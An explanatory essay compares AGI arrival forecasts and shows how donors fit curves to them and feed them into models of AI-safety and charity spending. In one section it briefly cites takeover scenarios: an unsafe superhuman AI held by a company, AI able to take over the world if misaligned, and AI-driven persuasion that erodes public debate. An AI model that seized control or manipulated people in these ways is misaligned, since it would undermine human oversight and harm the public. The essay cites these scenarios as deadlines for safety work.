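The earliest prominent dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 10, 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development much. The milestone is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the humans than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

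This is narrower than AGI. An AI that excels at AI research might still be unable to run a hospital or argue a case in court. The group has a separate milestone for AI that surpasses top human experts at virtually all tasks, and its members put the chance of that before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. This second forecast is closer to the definition of AGI used in spending models.

The forecast changed quickly. Less than three months earlier, the group member with the shortest timelines, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given the superhuman researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Then METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI accounted for most of the speedup. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in the most aggressive version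 of their model, an acceleration that large by November had less than a 4% chance.

They tried several simple extrapolations, which put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also reran their model and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required a smaller acceleration in May 2026, the dates became later, because growth from a higher starting point is slower. The methods rely on much of the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it appears. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup from 1.3-fold to threefold. The group published in a hurry and warned that the modeling might contain errors, but thought they were unlikely to change the conclusion.

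Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's finding but argues that faster AI research shows only that companies are automating AI research, not that the resulting systems will soon surpass experts in everything else. Surpassing those experts may require data from fields where data is slow to collect. People with long timelines usually expect the delay at this step, so METR's report gives them little reason to change their minds.

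Which date matters to a donor depends on what the money is for. If AI systems take over AI research in 2027, grants that pay human researchers to study how to train safe models may lose much of their value then, regardless of how AI is used in hospitals and courts. Grants for policy work might stay useful for longer. The superhuman-researcher date is therefore a reasonable deadline for the safety-research part of a portfolio, even though it is the wrong date for AGI.

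### How the forecasters have done

None of these AGI forecasts can be scored until AGI arrives, but many of the same people have also made short-term predictions. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd compared some of those predictions with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He found, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that most groups had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts were somewhat closer. The main exception was leaders of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic. What they predicted for six months ahead tended to happen in six to 18 months.

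Todd, a LEAP panelist, also scored his own forecasts. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue growth. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

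The December 2024 survey by AI Impacts contains the largest miss in the comparison. The median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

The LEAP panel's spring survey included a shorter-range example. METR measures the longest software tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete with 80% success. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

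These errors are a reason to move survey dates earlier, but they don't show how far. Nearly all come from one 18-month period and may share a cause. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and his own forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. Anyone who hedged the same way would have been wrong about many things at once when the faster trend continued. The errors also concern benchmarks and revenue more than the wider economy. Most forecasters expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd notes that they were right. The results so far don't refute the argument that AGI will arrive in the 2040s because businesses and institutions adapt slowly.

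Superforecasters underestimated recent progress on benchmarks more than experts did, yet their median AGI date in the LEAP survey is three years earlier than the experts'. A donor can't assume that the group with the best recent record has the most reliable long-range forecast.

### The percentiles side by side

The table lists the dates from each source. Where a source gives a different percentile, the cell includes it. The adjusted LEAP row applies the 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and interpolates between the published dates.

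| Source | When forecast | Event | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Oct 2022 | First general AI system, including robotics | 2030 | 2040 | 2072 |
| Metaculus | Oct 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | Mar 2028 | Nov 2030 | Oct 2036 |
| Metaculus | Oct 2026 | First weakly general AI system | Sep 2026 | Sep 2027 | Nov 2029 |
| AI Impacts | Oct 2023 | Machines can do all tasks better and more cheaply | 10% by 2027 | 2047 | – |
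| AI Impacts | Oct 2023 | Machines can do all occupations better and more cheaply | 10% by 2037 | 2116 | – |
| Adamczewski | Oct 2023 answers | All tasks or all occupations, merged | 20% by 2048 | – | 80% by 2103 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Apr–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | 2039 | 2050 | 2065 |
| LEAP experts, adjusted | Apr–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists | about 2042 | about 2057 | after 2065 |
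| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | Most panelists agree AGI exists, if they do so before 2100 | – | 2047 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | – | likely in 2027 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI surpasses top experts at virtually all tasks | – | 35–65% before 2028 | – |

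## Turning published percentiles into an arrival distribution

A spending model needs a probability for every year, but most forecasters publish only two or three dates. The modeller has to fill in the rest, usually by choosing a family of curves and finding the one that passes through the published dates. Cook and Corlouer's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk uses the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Equal steps along the bell curve correspond to equal ratios of waiting time, so if the wait until the 25% date is half the wait until the median, the wait until the 75% date is twice the wait until the median.

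Dickens had used the same curve a year earlier and gave reasons for it in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* The lognormal allows for a median that is wrong by a factor of ten, so someone who expects AGI in 30 years can still take 300 years seriously. It also has a fat tail, so a long period without AGI is a reason to expect a longer wait from then on. These are good reasons to want a curve with a long right tail, but other curves have one too. Adamczewski, who tried several families of curves on survey data, knew of no strong argument for any of them.

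### Two dates fix the curve

A lognormal curve has two unknowns, the median wait and the spread σ, so two percentiles are enough to determine it. If *T₁* and *T₂* are the waits until two published dates, then

σ = ln(*T₂* / *T₁*) / (*z₂* − *z₁*)

where *z* is the normal score of each percentile, meaning its distance from the middle of a bell curve in standard deviations. The score is −0.674 for 25%, zero for 50% and 0.674 for 75%. The chance of arrival within *t* years is then Φ(ln(*t* / median wait) / σ), where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given score.

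In October 2022, the Metaculus quartiles for the first general AI system were 2030, 2040 and 2072, which are 8, 18 and 50 years after 2022. Fitting a lognormal curve to the 25% and 50% dates gives a σ of ln(18/8) / 0.674, or about 1.20. The curve's 75% date is then 18 × 18/8 = 40.5 years away, in 2062, ten years earlier than the Metaculus date. No lognormal curve measured from 2022 passes through all three dates, so the modeller can match only two of them.

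| Dates used in the fit | σ | 25% | 50% | 75% | Chance within one year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% and 50% | 1.20 | 2030 | 2040 | 2062 | 0.8% | 14% |
| 50% and 75% | 1.51 | 2028 | 2040 | 2072 | 2.8% | 20% |
| 25% and 75% | 1.36 | 2030 | 2042 | 2072 | 1.4% | 15% |

Cook and Corlouer warn their model's users that the three pairings give different distributions. The differences are largest in the first few years, which matter most to a donor setting a budget now. A curve fitted to the 50% and 75% dates makes arrival in the first year more than three times as likely as one fitted to the 25% and 50% dates, although both have a median of 2040. The yearly hazard peaks at about 5% within three years on the first, wider curve, and at about 4.4% after six or seven years on the second.

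The choice of which percentiles to fit has already affected a published calculation. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, used a curve labelled "Metaculus" with quartiles of 2030, 2039 and 2060. Two months earlier, the 75% date on Metaculus had been 2072. A lognormal curve with a 25% date of 2030 and a median of 2039 has a 75% date between 2058 and 2060, depending on whether years are counted from 2022 or 2023, so Cook probably fitted the two earlier dates.

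Fitting the curve to the 10% and 50% dates is usually the better choice for a spending plan, because any error then falls in decades when the donor has already spent most of the money. The philosopher Toby Ord's forecast in *Broad Timelines* (2026) allows a rough check. His median is 2038 for transformative AI, which he defines loosely as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he separately puts the chance within five years at about 20%. A lognormal curve through his 10% and 50% dates gives 21% within five years, while one through his 50% and 90% dates gives 30%.

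Two curves with the same median can differ a great deal. Cook and Corlouer present results for a 2030 median from both their main model and a simpler alternative. The main model uses a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2030, which gives a σ of about 0.70. The alternative uses 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2040, which gives a σ of 1.20. The chance of AGI within two years of the start is 2% on the main model's curve and 12% on the alternative's. The two sets of results therefore rest on different forecasts as well as different models.

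A donor also has to check that a published date is a percentile. On a curve with a long right-hand tail, the single most likely year (the mode) comes well before the median. In the fit to the two earlier Metaculus dates, the mode is only about four years after the forecast, while the median is 18 years after it. *Broad Timelines* describes a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his median was 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, newspapers have confused the two by comparing the group's old most likely year with its new medians and reporting the difference as a change of mind.

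A modeller who can get the whole forecast does not need to fit a distribution to its percentiles. Metaculus represents a forecast on a date question as a cumulative curve of about 200 points, which a numerical spending model could use directly.

### A curve that starts at zero

Under a lognormal distribution, the hazard rate for AGI arrival always starts at zero, climbs to a peak and then declines slowly, whatever the forecaster thinks about the next few months. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that this makes arrival in the next few years too unlikely. They write that giving those years more weight would inevitably raise the initial spending rate, though the schedule some years later would probably look similar.

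The size of the error depends on the spread. The curve for the main model's 2030 median (σ = 0.70) puts the chance of AGI at 0.1% in the first year and 50% within eight years. A donor who thinks some company may already be close to AGI cannot express that with a 25% date and a median. The error nearly disappears when the curve is wide and the wait is short. Fits to the Metaculus dates of October 2026 (March 2028, November 2030 and October 2036) put the chance of the first general AI system within a year at between 14% and 19%, depending on which pair of dates is used, so only the probabilities for the first few months are clearly too low.

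A modeller could add the missing probability by hand, for example by spreading 10% of the weight evenly over the next three years and leaving 90% on the lognormal curve. That would raise the first-year chance on the main model's 2030 curve from 0.1% to about 3.5%. The 10% is a guess, but so is the original near-zero chance, which nobody chose deliberately. The modeller could instead start the curve at an earlier date, so that the hazard has already risen when the plan begins.

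### Using a forecast made years ago

A curve that starts in the past gives some probability to years that have passed without AGI. The modeller has to remove that probability and scale up the rest. If *S(t)* is the probability that AGI has not arrived after *t* years, and *s* years have passed without it, the updated probability of no arrival by *t* is *S(t)* / *S(s)*.

Under the curve fitted to the 25% and 50% dates of the October 2022 Metaculus forecast, the first general AI system had a 10.6% chance of arriving by October 2026. Since it had not arrived, the modeller has to divide each remaining year's probability by 0.894. This moves the quartiles from 2030, 2040 and 2062 to about 2032, 2043 and 2067, and the chance of arrival in the next year becomes 4.2%. If the modeller had instead restarted the old curve in 2026 with the same waiting times, that chance would be 0.8%.

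The example also shows the fat tail that Dickens wanted. After four years without AGI, the median further wait is only about one year shorter than it was in 2022. If AGI had still not arrived by 2040, the median further wait would be 22 years, longer than it was in 2022.

Conditioning on no arrival so far matters most for forecasts of early arrival. Cook's "short timelines" curve had quartiles of 2025, 2027 and 2030, so by late 2026 more than a third of its probability was on dates that had already passed. Removing that probability moves the median from 2027 to about 2029. The correction is small for the 2020 biological-anchors report, which gave transformative AI only an 8% chance of arriving by 2030.

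The correction accounts only for the absence of AGI. Between 2022 and 2026, Metaculus users also saw how fast AI was improving, and they moved their median from 2040 to November 2030. Conditioning alone would have moved it to 2043. A donor should therefore condition an old forecast only when there is no newer one.

Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy forecasts AGI using only how much effort has gone into AI since the field began in 1956 and the fact that nobody has yet succeeded. He defined AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. As Epoch AI explains, counting each calendar year as one attempt gives 65 failures by 2021. Laplace's rule, the simplest way to update on these failures, divides one by the number of failures plus two, which gives a 1.5% chance of success in the next year. Davidson also considered counting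 each 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system as an attempt. A doubling then counts as about 70 attempts, so the yearly chance is higher when companies are rapidly increasing their training budgets. Because the count of attempts starts in 1956, this approach does not force the chance of AGI next year to be near zero.

### Curves made from thousands of answers

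Published survey percentiles themselves come from fitted curves. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, AI Impacts fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's three answers. Like a lognormal, a gamma distribution has two parameters, so it generally cannot match all three. Adamczewski found that the worst fits matched two of the answers but not the third. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, the combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

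The method of combining the answers matters more, and two surveys that collected identical answers could publish different percentiles if they combined them differently. Pooling by the median instead of the average lowers the probability of arrival by early dates and raises it for late ones, so the combined curve is narrower. Adamczewski's merged forecast, which uses the median, has a 50% date of 2073. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports another survey of machine-learning researchers, uses a third method, taking the median of the respondents' fitted parameters.

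The form of the question also affects the forecasts. For all tasks, the combined 50% date was 17 years away among respondents asked for a number of years and 34 years away among those asked for probabilities within fixed periods. AI Impacts weighted the two versions equally because it did not know which was more accurate. The published 2047 date therefore falls between the two groups' dates, and the early tail of the combined distribution comes disproportionately from the group asked for a number of years.

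A lognormal curve fits the combined answers tolerably for tasks but badly for occupations. For all tasks, Adamczewski's reconstruction of the original method gives 20%, 50% and 80% dates of 2031, 2047 and 2110. A lognormal curve through the first two dates puts the 80% date at 2095. For all occupations, the dates are 2051, 2110 and 2843. A curve through the first two puts the 80% date at 2293, and a curve through the last two puts the 20% date at 2032, almost two decades too early. The fit is poor because one large group of respondents thought full automation almost certain by 2080 and by 2100, while another thought it almost impossible, and a curve with a single peak cannot represent both groups.

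### The event and the deadline

The models treat the forecast event as the moment when safety spending stops helping, but that moment may come earlier. Kokotajlo argued in *The date of AI Takeover* (2020) that the date that matters for planning is the point of no return, after which people trying to reduce the risk can do little about it. He gave three examples. A company might have a superhuman AI that it has not released and cannot make safe, while rivals are about to build their own. Weaker AI might become so profitable that slowing its development is politically impossible. Or AI-driven persuasion might damage public debate so badly that governments no longer take warnings about AI risk seriously. In the last two cases, AGI could still be years away.

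Ord chose the threshold for his forecast in *Broad Timelines* with the deadline for making AI safe in mind. His examples include AI able to take over the world and AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. A reader objected that these are vague and might happen at quite different times. Ord agreed but said he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. The date when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, for example, depends heavily on the hardest few jobs, including some that people might reserve for humans for legal reasons. A forecaster who used that definition would still have to estimate how the date relates to the deadline for making AI safe. A donor has to make this estimate whichever published forecast the model uses.

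The simplest way to account for a point of no return before AGI is to subtract a lead time from AGI's arrival date. Suppose a donor thinks the point of no return comes three years before AGI. On the 2022 Metaculus curve fitted to the two earlier dates, AGI has a 25% chance of arriving within eight years, so the point of no return has a 25% chance of passing within five. But this includes a 7% chance that it had already passed in 2022, when the donor could no longer help. Excluding those cases, the chance is 20%, compared with 14% if the deadline is the arrival of AGI itself.

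A fixed lead time may be too simple, since Kokotajlo also said that influence might fade over several years and might already be fading. A spending model could represent this by making each dollar achieve less as AGI approaches. The donor would then need to estimate how quickly influence fades, which none of the three kinds of forecast provides.

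## Two simpler models and the spending rates they give

In August 2021 Dickens published a program that takes a probability distribution for when AGI arrives and returns a spending schedule. It treats everyone who funds AI safety as a single donor. Dickens had already worked for about 200 hours on models in which civilization risks extinction in every period, without solving any of them. The 2021 model is easier to solve because its only dangerous moment is the arrival of AGI.

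### One decision per decade

The donor starts with a sum of money and chooses, once a decade, what share of it to spend on safety research. The rest earns investment returns. The plan covers two centuries with twenty decisions, because the optimization software could not handle the two hundred that yearly decisions would require.

The donor doesn't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. Dickens gives both quantities a lognormal distribution. If the donor has bought too little research by the time AGI arrives, everyone dies and the payoff is zero. If the donor has bought enough, the leftover money can go to whatever good uses exist by then, and the payoff is the logarithm of that money. The best schedule is the one that maximizes the sum, over all decades, of

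P(AGI arrives in that decade) × P(research bought so far is enough) × ln(capital left)

Spending raises the second factor and lowers the third.

The model has no returns exponent. Money turns into research instantly and at any scale, so ten times the budget buys ten times the research, even within a single decade. Returns diminish only because the donor is unsure how much research is necessary. Once there is enough research for most plausible cases, more adds little to the chance of survival.

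### Three median dates

Dickens reported results for three median dates, counted from 2021.

| Median date of AGI | Best spending rate |
|---|---|
| Around 2050 | Peak of 3% a year, within a few decades of the median; less after it |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |
| 10 years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI has not arrived |

Spending falls after the median date partly because a lognormal hazard declines after its peak, and partly because the research bought earlier still counts.

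In the 100-year case, the donor spends nothing for 50 years, even though AGI could arrive in that time. Dickens illustrates the lognormal with a forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance within 30 years and 95% within 300. If the 100-year curve is equally wide in relative terms, AGI has about a 31% chance of arriving during those 50 years. The donor in effect gives up on those cases, because money left to grow at 5% for 50 years buys more than eleven times as much research.

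The yearly rates are also slightly low. Dickens equates 30% of capital per decade with 3% a year, but ignoring investment returns, a donor who spends a constant share of the remaining money each year needs a rate of 3.5% to spend 30% of the starting capital in ten years. If the 5% figure likewise stands for half the capital in a decade, the equivalent constant rate is 6.7%.

Only the first of the three medians comes from a published forecast. Dickens took it from AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a review that AI Impacts later extended to include its own 2016 survey. Seven older surveys, with between 21 and 72 respondents each, gave medians from 2035 to 2050. Several recruited their respondents at AGI conferences, where people were probably more optimistic than most. The 2016 survey gave 2056 or later with one wording of the question and 2106 or later with another. A date around 2050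 is a fair compromise, and it leads to a plan that peaks at 3% within a few decades. But the same review also supports a much later start. A donor who preferred the 2016 survey's second wording would have had a median at least 85 years away, close to the 100-year case, and would have spent nothing for decades.

The biological-anchors median of 2052 would have given nearly the same result as 2050. The Metaculus median of November 2030 is harder to use because it is now four years away and falls inside the model's first step. Since the model sets spending only once a decade, a donor can't use it to decide whether to spend most of the money this year or in five years.

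### Why the rate stays at or below 5%

A donor who expects AGI in ten years and fears extinction still spends only 5% a year because leftover money has value in the model. In an earlier draft, leftover money had no value and the donor only minimized the chance of extinction. The best schedules in that draft spent a much larger share of the budget each decade. With short timelines and low investment returns, the donor spent a little each decade and then everything that remained at once, usually in the decade of greatest risk or just before it. With long timelines or high returns, the donor always kept some money in reserve.

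Dickens dropped that version because it made the question too easy, since someone who can buy only safety research should obviously buy a lot of it. Adding a second use for the money made it harder to show that shorter timelines call for faster spending, but the result still held.

The size of the effect depends on the unit in which the model counts money, a choice that Dickens's essay does not discuss. Changing the unit normally doesn't affect which option a logarithmic payoff favors, because it adds the same constant to every outcome. In this model it can, because extinction always counts as zero. Suppose the donor has $10 billion and could spend half of it to improve a 50% chance of survival. If the model counts money in dollars, spending half lowers the logarithm of the fund only from 23.0 to 22.3, and the purchase is worthwhile if it raises the chance of survival to about 52%. If the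 model counts in billions of dollars, with the same AI timelines, the logarithm falls from 2.3 to 1.6, and the chance has to reach about 72%.

William Kiely, a reader, objected to the payoff on altruistic grounds. If friendly AGI arrives and can deal with all later risks, humanity gets a future of astronomical value, and the donor's remaining capital might at most slightly speed up the settlement of space. The donor should then follow what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the maxipok rule and maximize the probability of an acceptable outcome, regardless of how much money is left. Kiely pointed out that Dickens's donor accepts a somewhat higher risk of extinction to be richer afterward, and so spends too little.

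Dickens replied that he had no well-formed view of the world after AGI and preferred the new version because it gave a stronger result, even if it was not more accurate. Kiely then suggested splitting the money into one fund for AI safety and another for everything else, each with its own spending rate. He found it strange that the same dollar could go only to safety research before AGI but to any cause afterward. Dickens agreed that this was unrealistic. He had kept a single cause to make the problem solvable, since he mainly wanted to know whether timelines affect the choice between giving now and giving later.

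That reply defends the result that donors spend faster when AGI is closer, which both versions of the model give, but not the 5% rate. Only one version gives that rate, so it is a poor guide for a donor who sees no use for money after AGI. The larger 2022 model from the Center on Long-Term Risk counts only the chance of success, though Cook and Corlouer mention that a donor may also value leftover money.

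Dickens's *Donation timing under uncertainty about AI timelines*, from May 2026, makes the opposite assumption, that leftover money is worthless. It gives a first-year spending rate of about 20% for a seven-year median, and the rate is much the same on a lognormal curve as on a Pareto curve, which has a fatter tail. The rate is inversely proportional to the median wait if the curve keeps its relative width, so a ten-year median would give about 14%, nearly three times the 2021 rate. The assumption about leftover money does not explain the whole difference, because the 2026 rule also assumes equal yearly donations and no investment returns.

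The return on saving can matter as much as the date. When another reader asked how the 2021 model would apply to people's time, Dickens reran it with recruitment in place of investment. He assumed that the field had 1% of the labor it would need and that recruiting would grow it by 20% a year. With the median date for AGI still at 2050, the best plan was to only recruit until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labor into research. Under this plan, no research gets done before AGI in the half of cases where it arrives before 2050, but the field starts with so little labor that early research would rarely have been enough anyway. Dickens was not sure that he had modeled labor correctly.

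Dickens thought it more than 50% likely that donors focused on the long-term future were giving too slowly. He also expected their giving to rise a good deal without any change of plan, as the field's capacity grew and more of their wealth became easy to sell.

### Fast and slow charity

AGI timelines also matter to donors who don't fund AI safety. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* (Cook, 2022) presents a model for funders of global health and animal welfare, which divides interventions into two types. *Fast* interventions do all their good at once. Examples are pain relief and paying people to eat fewer animal products, which works only while the payments last. *Slow* interventions, which include most of the best-value ones, keep producing benefits for years. Examples are schooling that raises a child's later earnings and better animal welfare laws.

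Cook assumes that slow interventions stop producing benefits when AGI arrives, since everyone will then be either dead or living in plenty. A funder who knew that AGI was a year away would fund only fast interventions, while one who is unsure of the date has to discount later benefits by the chance that AGI comes first.

The model keeps track of the funder's money *M* and a stock *B* of lasting benefits. With yearly spending *F* on fast interventions and *S* on slow ones,

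yearly change in *M* = *rM* − *F* − *S*

yearly change in *B* = *c* × *S*^α − *λB*

where *r* is the investment return, *c* is the effectiveness of slow spending, α is its returns exponent, and *λ* is the rate at which old benefits fade. The value of a year is the benefit from that year's fast spending plus *B*, multiplied by the survival probability. Cook adds a term for a possible one-year warning of AGI, in which case the funder puts all the remaining money into fast interventions. An ordinary discount rate covers other catastrophes and the loss of good opportunities.

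In Cook's main example, money earns 5% a year, the discount rate is 3%, and there is a 50% chance of a warning. The best fast intervention does five times as much good in its first year as the best slow one, but only a quarter as much over the long run, ignoring AGI and the discount rate. Cook ran the example with two forecasts. Under the first, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 75% chance by 2061. Under the second, it has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 75% chance by 2040. The shorter timelines led to more spending on fast interventions. Cook showed the spending schedules only as graphs and did not report yearly rates.

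A rough calculation from the same inputs suggests how strong the effect is. If a slow intervention produces one unit of benefit a year at first, and a fast one produces five units once, Cook's ratios imply that the slow one produces 20 units in total, so its benefit fades by about 5% a year. With the 3% discount, that total is worth 12.5 units, or 2.5 times as much as the fast one. On lognormal curves starting in 2022, the AGI hazard peaks at about 4.5% a year for the longer forecast and 10% for the shorter. If these peak rates are treated as constant and added to the discount rate, the slow intervention is worth 1.6 times as much as the fast one under the longer forecast and 1.1 times as much under the shorter. The fast one would be worth more only if the hazard were above about 12% a year. Since the hazard falls after its peak, the true effect is a little weaker.

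On either forecast, the first dollar should still go to the best slow intervention. The funder also buys fast interventions because each slow opportunity is worse than the last. Cook notes that, for this reason, some of the fast spending in the example would happen even without an AGI forecast.

Cook offered the model as an illustration rather than a basis for decisions, and warned that it is sensitive to its inputs. It assumes that opportunities never get better or worse. Cook called the treatment of the discount rate "slapdash", and squeezed the arrival distribution into a limited period so that the program could run, which leaves a jump in the curve. Cook only weakly endorsed the practical advice that funders should count the chance of AGI when they evaluate slow interventions, spend a little faster overall, and perhaps prepare ways to spend quickly after a warning.

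Cook's model assumes that slow interventions help from the first year, but they may take longer. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* (2025) notes that even a company's promise to treat animals better can take years to improve any particular animal's life. Such a promise loses more value under short timelines than an intervention that starts working immediately.

One commenter said it "almost seems like parody" for a funder who became convinced AGI was imminent to put everything into quick welfare gains instead of trying to influence what was coming. Cook later gave up part of the idea, agreeing in the discussion of *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?* (ScienceMon, 2025) that dumping money at the last minute was "a bit silly". Cook still thought that donors should give faster, because capital would probably be useless after AGI.

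### Money that would never be spent

Cook also used Metaculus dates to estimate how much donated money would do no good because of AGI. If a small donor gives to a charity that a large foundation would otherwise have funded fully, the foundation saves that amount for later. The gift then does good only if the foundation spends the saved money before AGI. A foundation that spends 5% of its current capital a year will have spent half of it if AGI arrives in ten years.

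In *Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent*, Cook applied this to Open Philanthropy's giving to global health. The foundation had said in 2022 that its best strategy was to spend 8–10% of the relevant assets a year, but Cook put its past rate at roughly 2–5% and gave it only about a 20% chance of reaching the target. Using Metaculus forecasts of a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2039, Cook estimated that a small donor's gift was worth 55% of its apparent value, or about 35% if those dates were 2027 and 2030. A reader pointed out that the foundation might still find uses for its money during a gradual transition to advanced AI, and accounting for this raised the 55% estimate by about five percentage points. Cook was confident that the effect is real but thought it was probably smaller than these estimates.

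## How the 2022 model of research and influence spending works

In Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model, the funder divides its budget between research and influence and can change the budget at any time, whereas Dickens's donor buys only research and sets the budget once a decade. The funder only wants AGI to go well, and users can decide what that means, for example that AGI doesn't cause an existential catastrophe. The model comes with a program that takes a user's inputs and returns a spending schedule.

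In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. *Research* covers whatever would help make AGI safe if the funder fully controlled its development, such as technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models. *Influence* is the degree of control the funder actually has over that development, for instance through policy or personal connections with AI developers. Each achieves little without the other, because someone has to know what to advise the company building AGI, and the company has to listen.

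### Money, research and influence

The model keeps track of the funder's money *M*, the stock of research *R* and the stock of influence *I*. If the funder spends *x* a year on research and *y* a year on influence, then

yearly change in *M* = *r*(*t*) × *M* − *x* − *y*

yearly change in *R* = *x*^η_R × *R*^α_R − λ_R × *R*

yearly change in *I* = *y*^η_I × *I*^α_I × *c*(*t*) − λ_I × *I*

The spending rate is (*x* + *y*) / *M*. Unspent money grows at a rate *r*(*t*) that changes over time. The returns exponents η_R and η_I set how quickly returns diminish within a year, while α_R and α_I set how the existing stock affects the cost of adding to it. Research gets cheaper as it accumulates if α_R is positive, perhaps because researchers have split the problem into parts that many people can work on at once, and more expensive if α_R is negative, perhaps because progress depends on a few hard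 problems or because newcomers have more to learn. The stocks decay at the rates λ_R and λ_I. The factor *c*(*t*) falls as more people compete to influence AI developers.

Cook and Corlouer give the decay rates as negative numbers, but their influence equation subtracts the negative rate, so influence would grow by 25% a year on its own in a model built from the equation as written. The equations above subtract positive rates instead.

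The model's equations leave out safety research that other people fund. Cook and Corlouer expect this to be the model's biggest weakness, especially for long timelines. A user can roughly correct for it by letting research grow on its own, or by raising the discount rate to account for the chance that someone else solves the problem first. In the model, the funder also cannot delay AGI, however much influence it buys.

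### The inputs

The model has about 40 inputs. The estimates are Cook's, and Corlouer does not necessarily endorse them. Cook reports spending "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more". The table lists the main inputs, with Cook's 90% confidence intervals where the post gives them.

| Input | Value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Starting capital | $4 billion | $1–15 billion |
| Growth of capital in 2022 | 20% a year | 5–40% |
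| Eventual growth of capital | 8.5% a year | 3–15% |
| Discount rate | 2% a year | 0.5–5% |
| Returns exponent, research (η_R) | 0.3 | 0.1–0.6 |
| Returns exponent, influence (η_I) | 0.2 | 0.1–0.5 |
| Effect of existing research on its price (α_R) | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Effect of existing influence on its price (α_I) | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
| Decay of research (λ_R) | 3% a year | 1–20% |
| Decay of influence (λ_I) | 25% a year | 15–300% |
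| Lowest value of *c*, with 2015 = 1 | 0.02 | 0.001–0.1 |

The starting capital is based on an estimate that donors in the effective altruism movement held $32.3 billion. Cook assumed about 15% of that was for AI. More than half of the total belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks after the model came out. Without his fortune, the same method gives starting capital of about $2.3 billion.

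The model's growth rate also depends on Bankman-Fried's fortune. Cook put the movement's wealth at $10 billion in 2015 and $32.3 billion in mid-2022, and calculated the growth as 21% a year. The two figures actually imply 17–20%, depending on when in 2015 the count starts. Without Bankman-Fried, growth was about 6% a year. In the model, the rate falls, mostly within ten years, from 20% towards 8.5%, Cook's figure for the historical return on shares in large American companies. Unspent money nearly quadruples over those ten years. Growth is always proportional to existing capital, so the model cannot represent the arrival of a new billionaire donor. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a steady flow of new funders and doubted that it would change the recommendations much.

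Cook based the returns exponents on intuition about how unequal projects are. With η_R = 0.3, the best 20% of research spending produces about 60% of the output. Cook suggested checking this against citations or readers' votes on research posts, but did not do so. The exponent for influence is lower because opportunities vary so much in price. A person who builds up the AI safety community might cost $100,000 a year, while a large enough stake in an AI company to affect its decisions might cost $100 million.

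To estimate how quickly research loses its value, Cook guessed that if AGI did not arrive until 2050, between 1% and 30% of current research on large language models would still be useful. Over the 28 years from 2022, that implies a decay rate between 4% and 16% a year. The post divides by 38 years instead, which gives 3–12%, and the model uses 3%. At that rate, 43% of the research would still be useful in 2050. A 3% rate may still be reasonable for the whole stock of research, since some safety research doesn't depend on any particular kind of AI. Influence decays much faster, losing half its value in 2.8 years, because the companies where the funder has contacts may fall behind.

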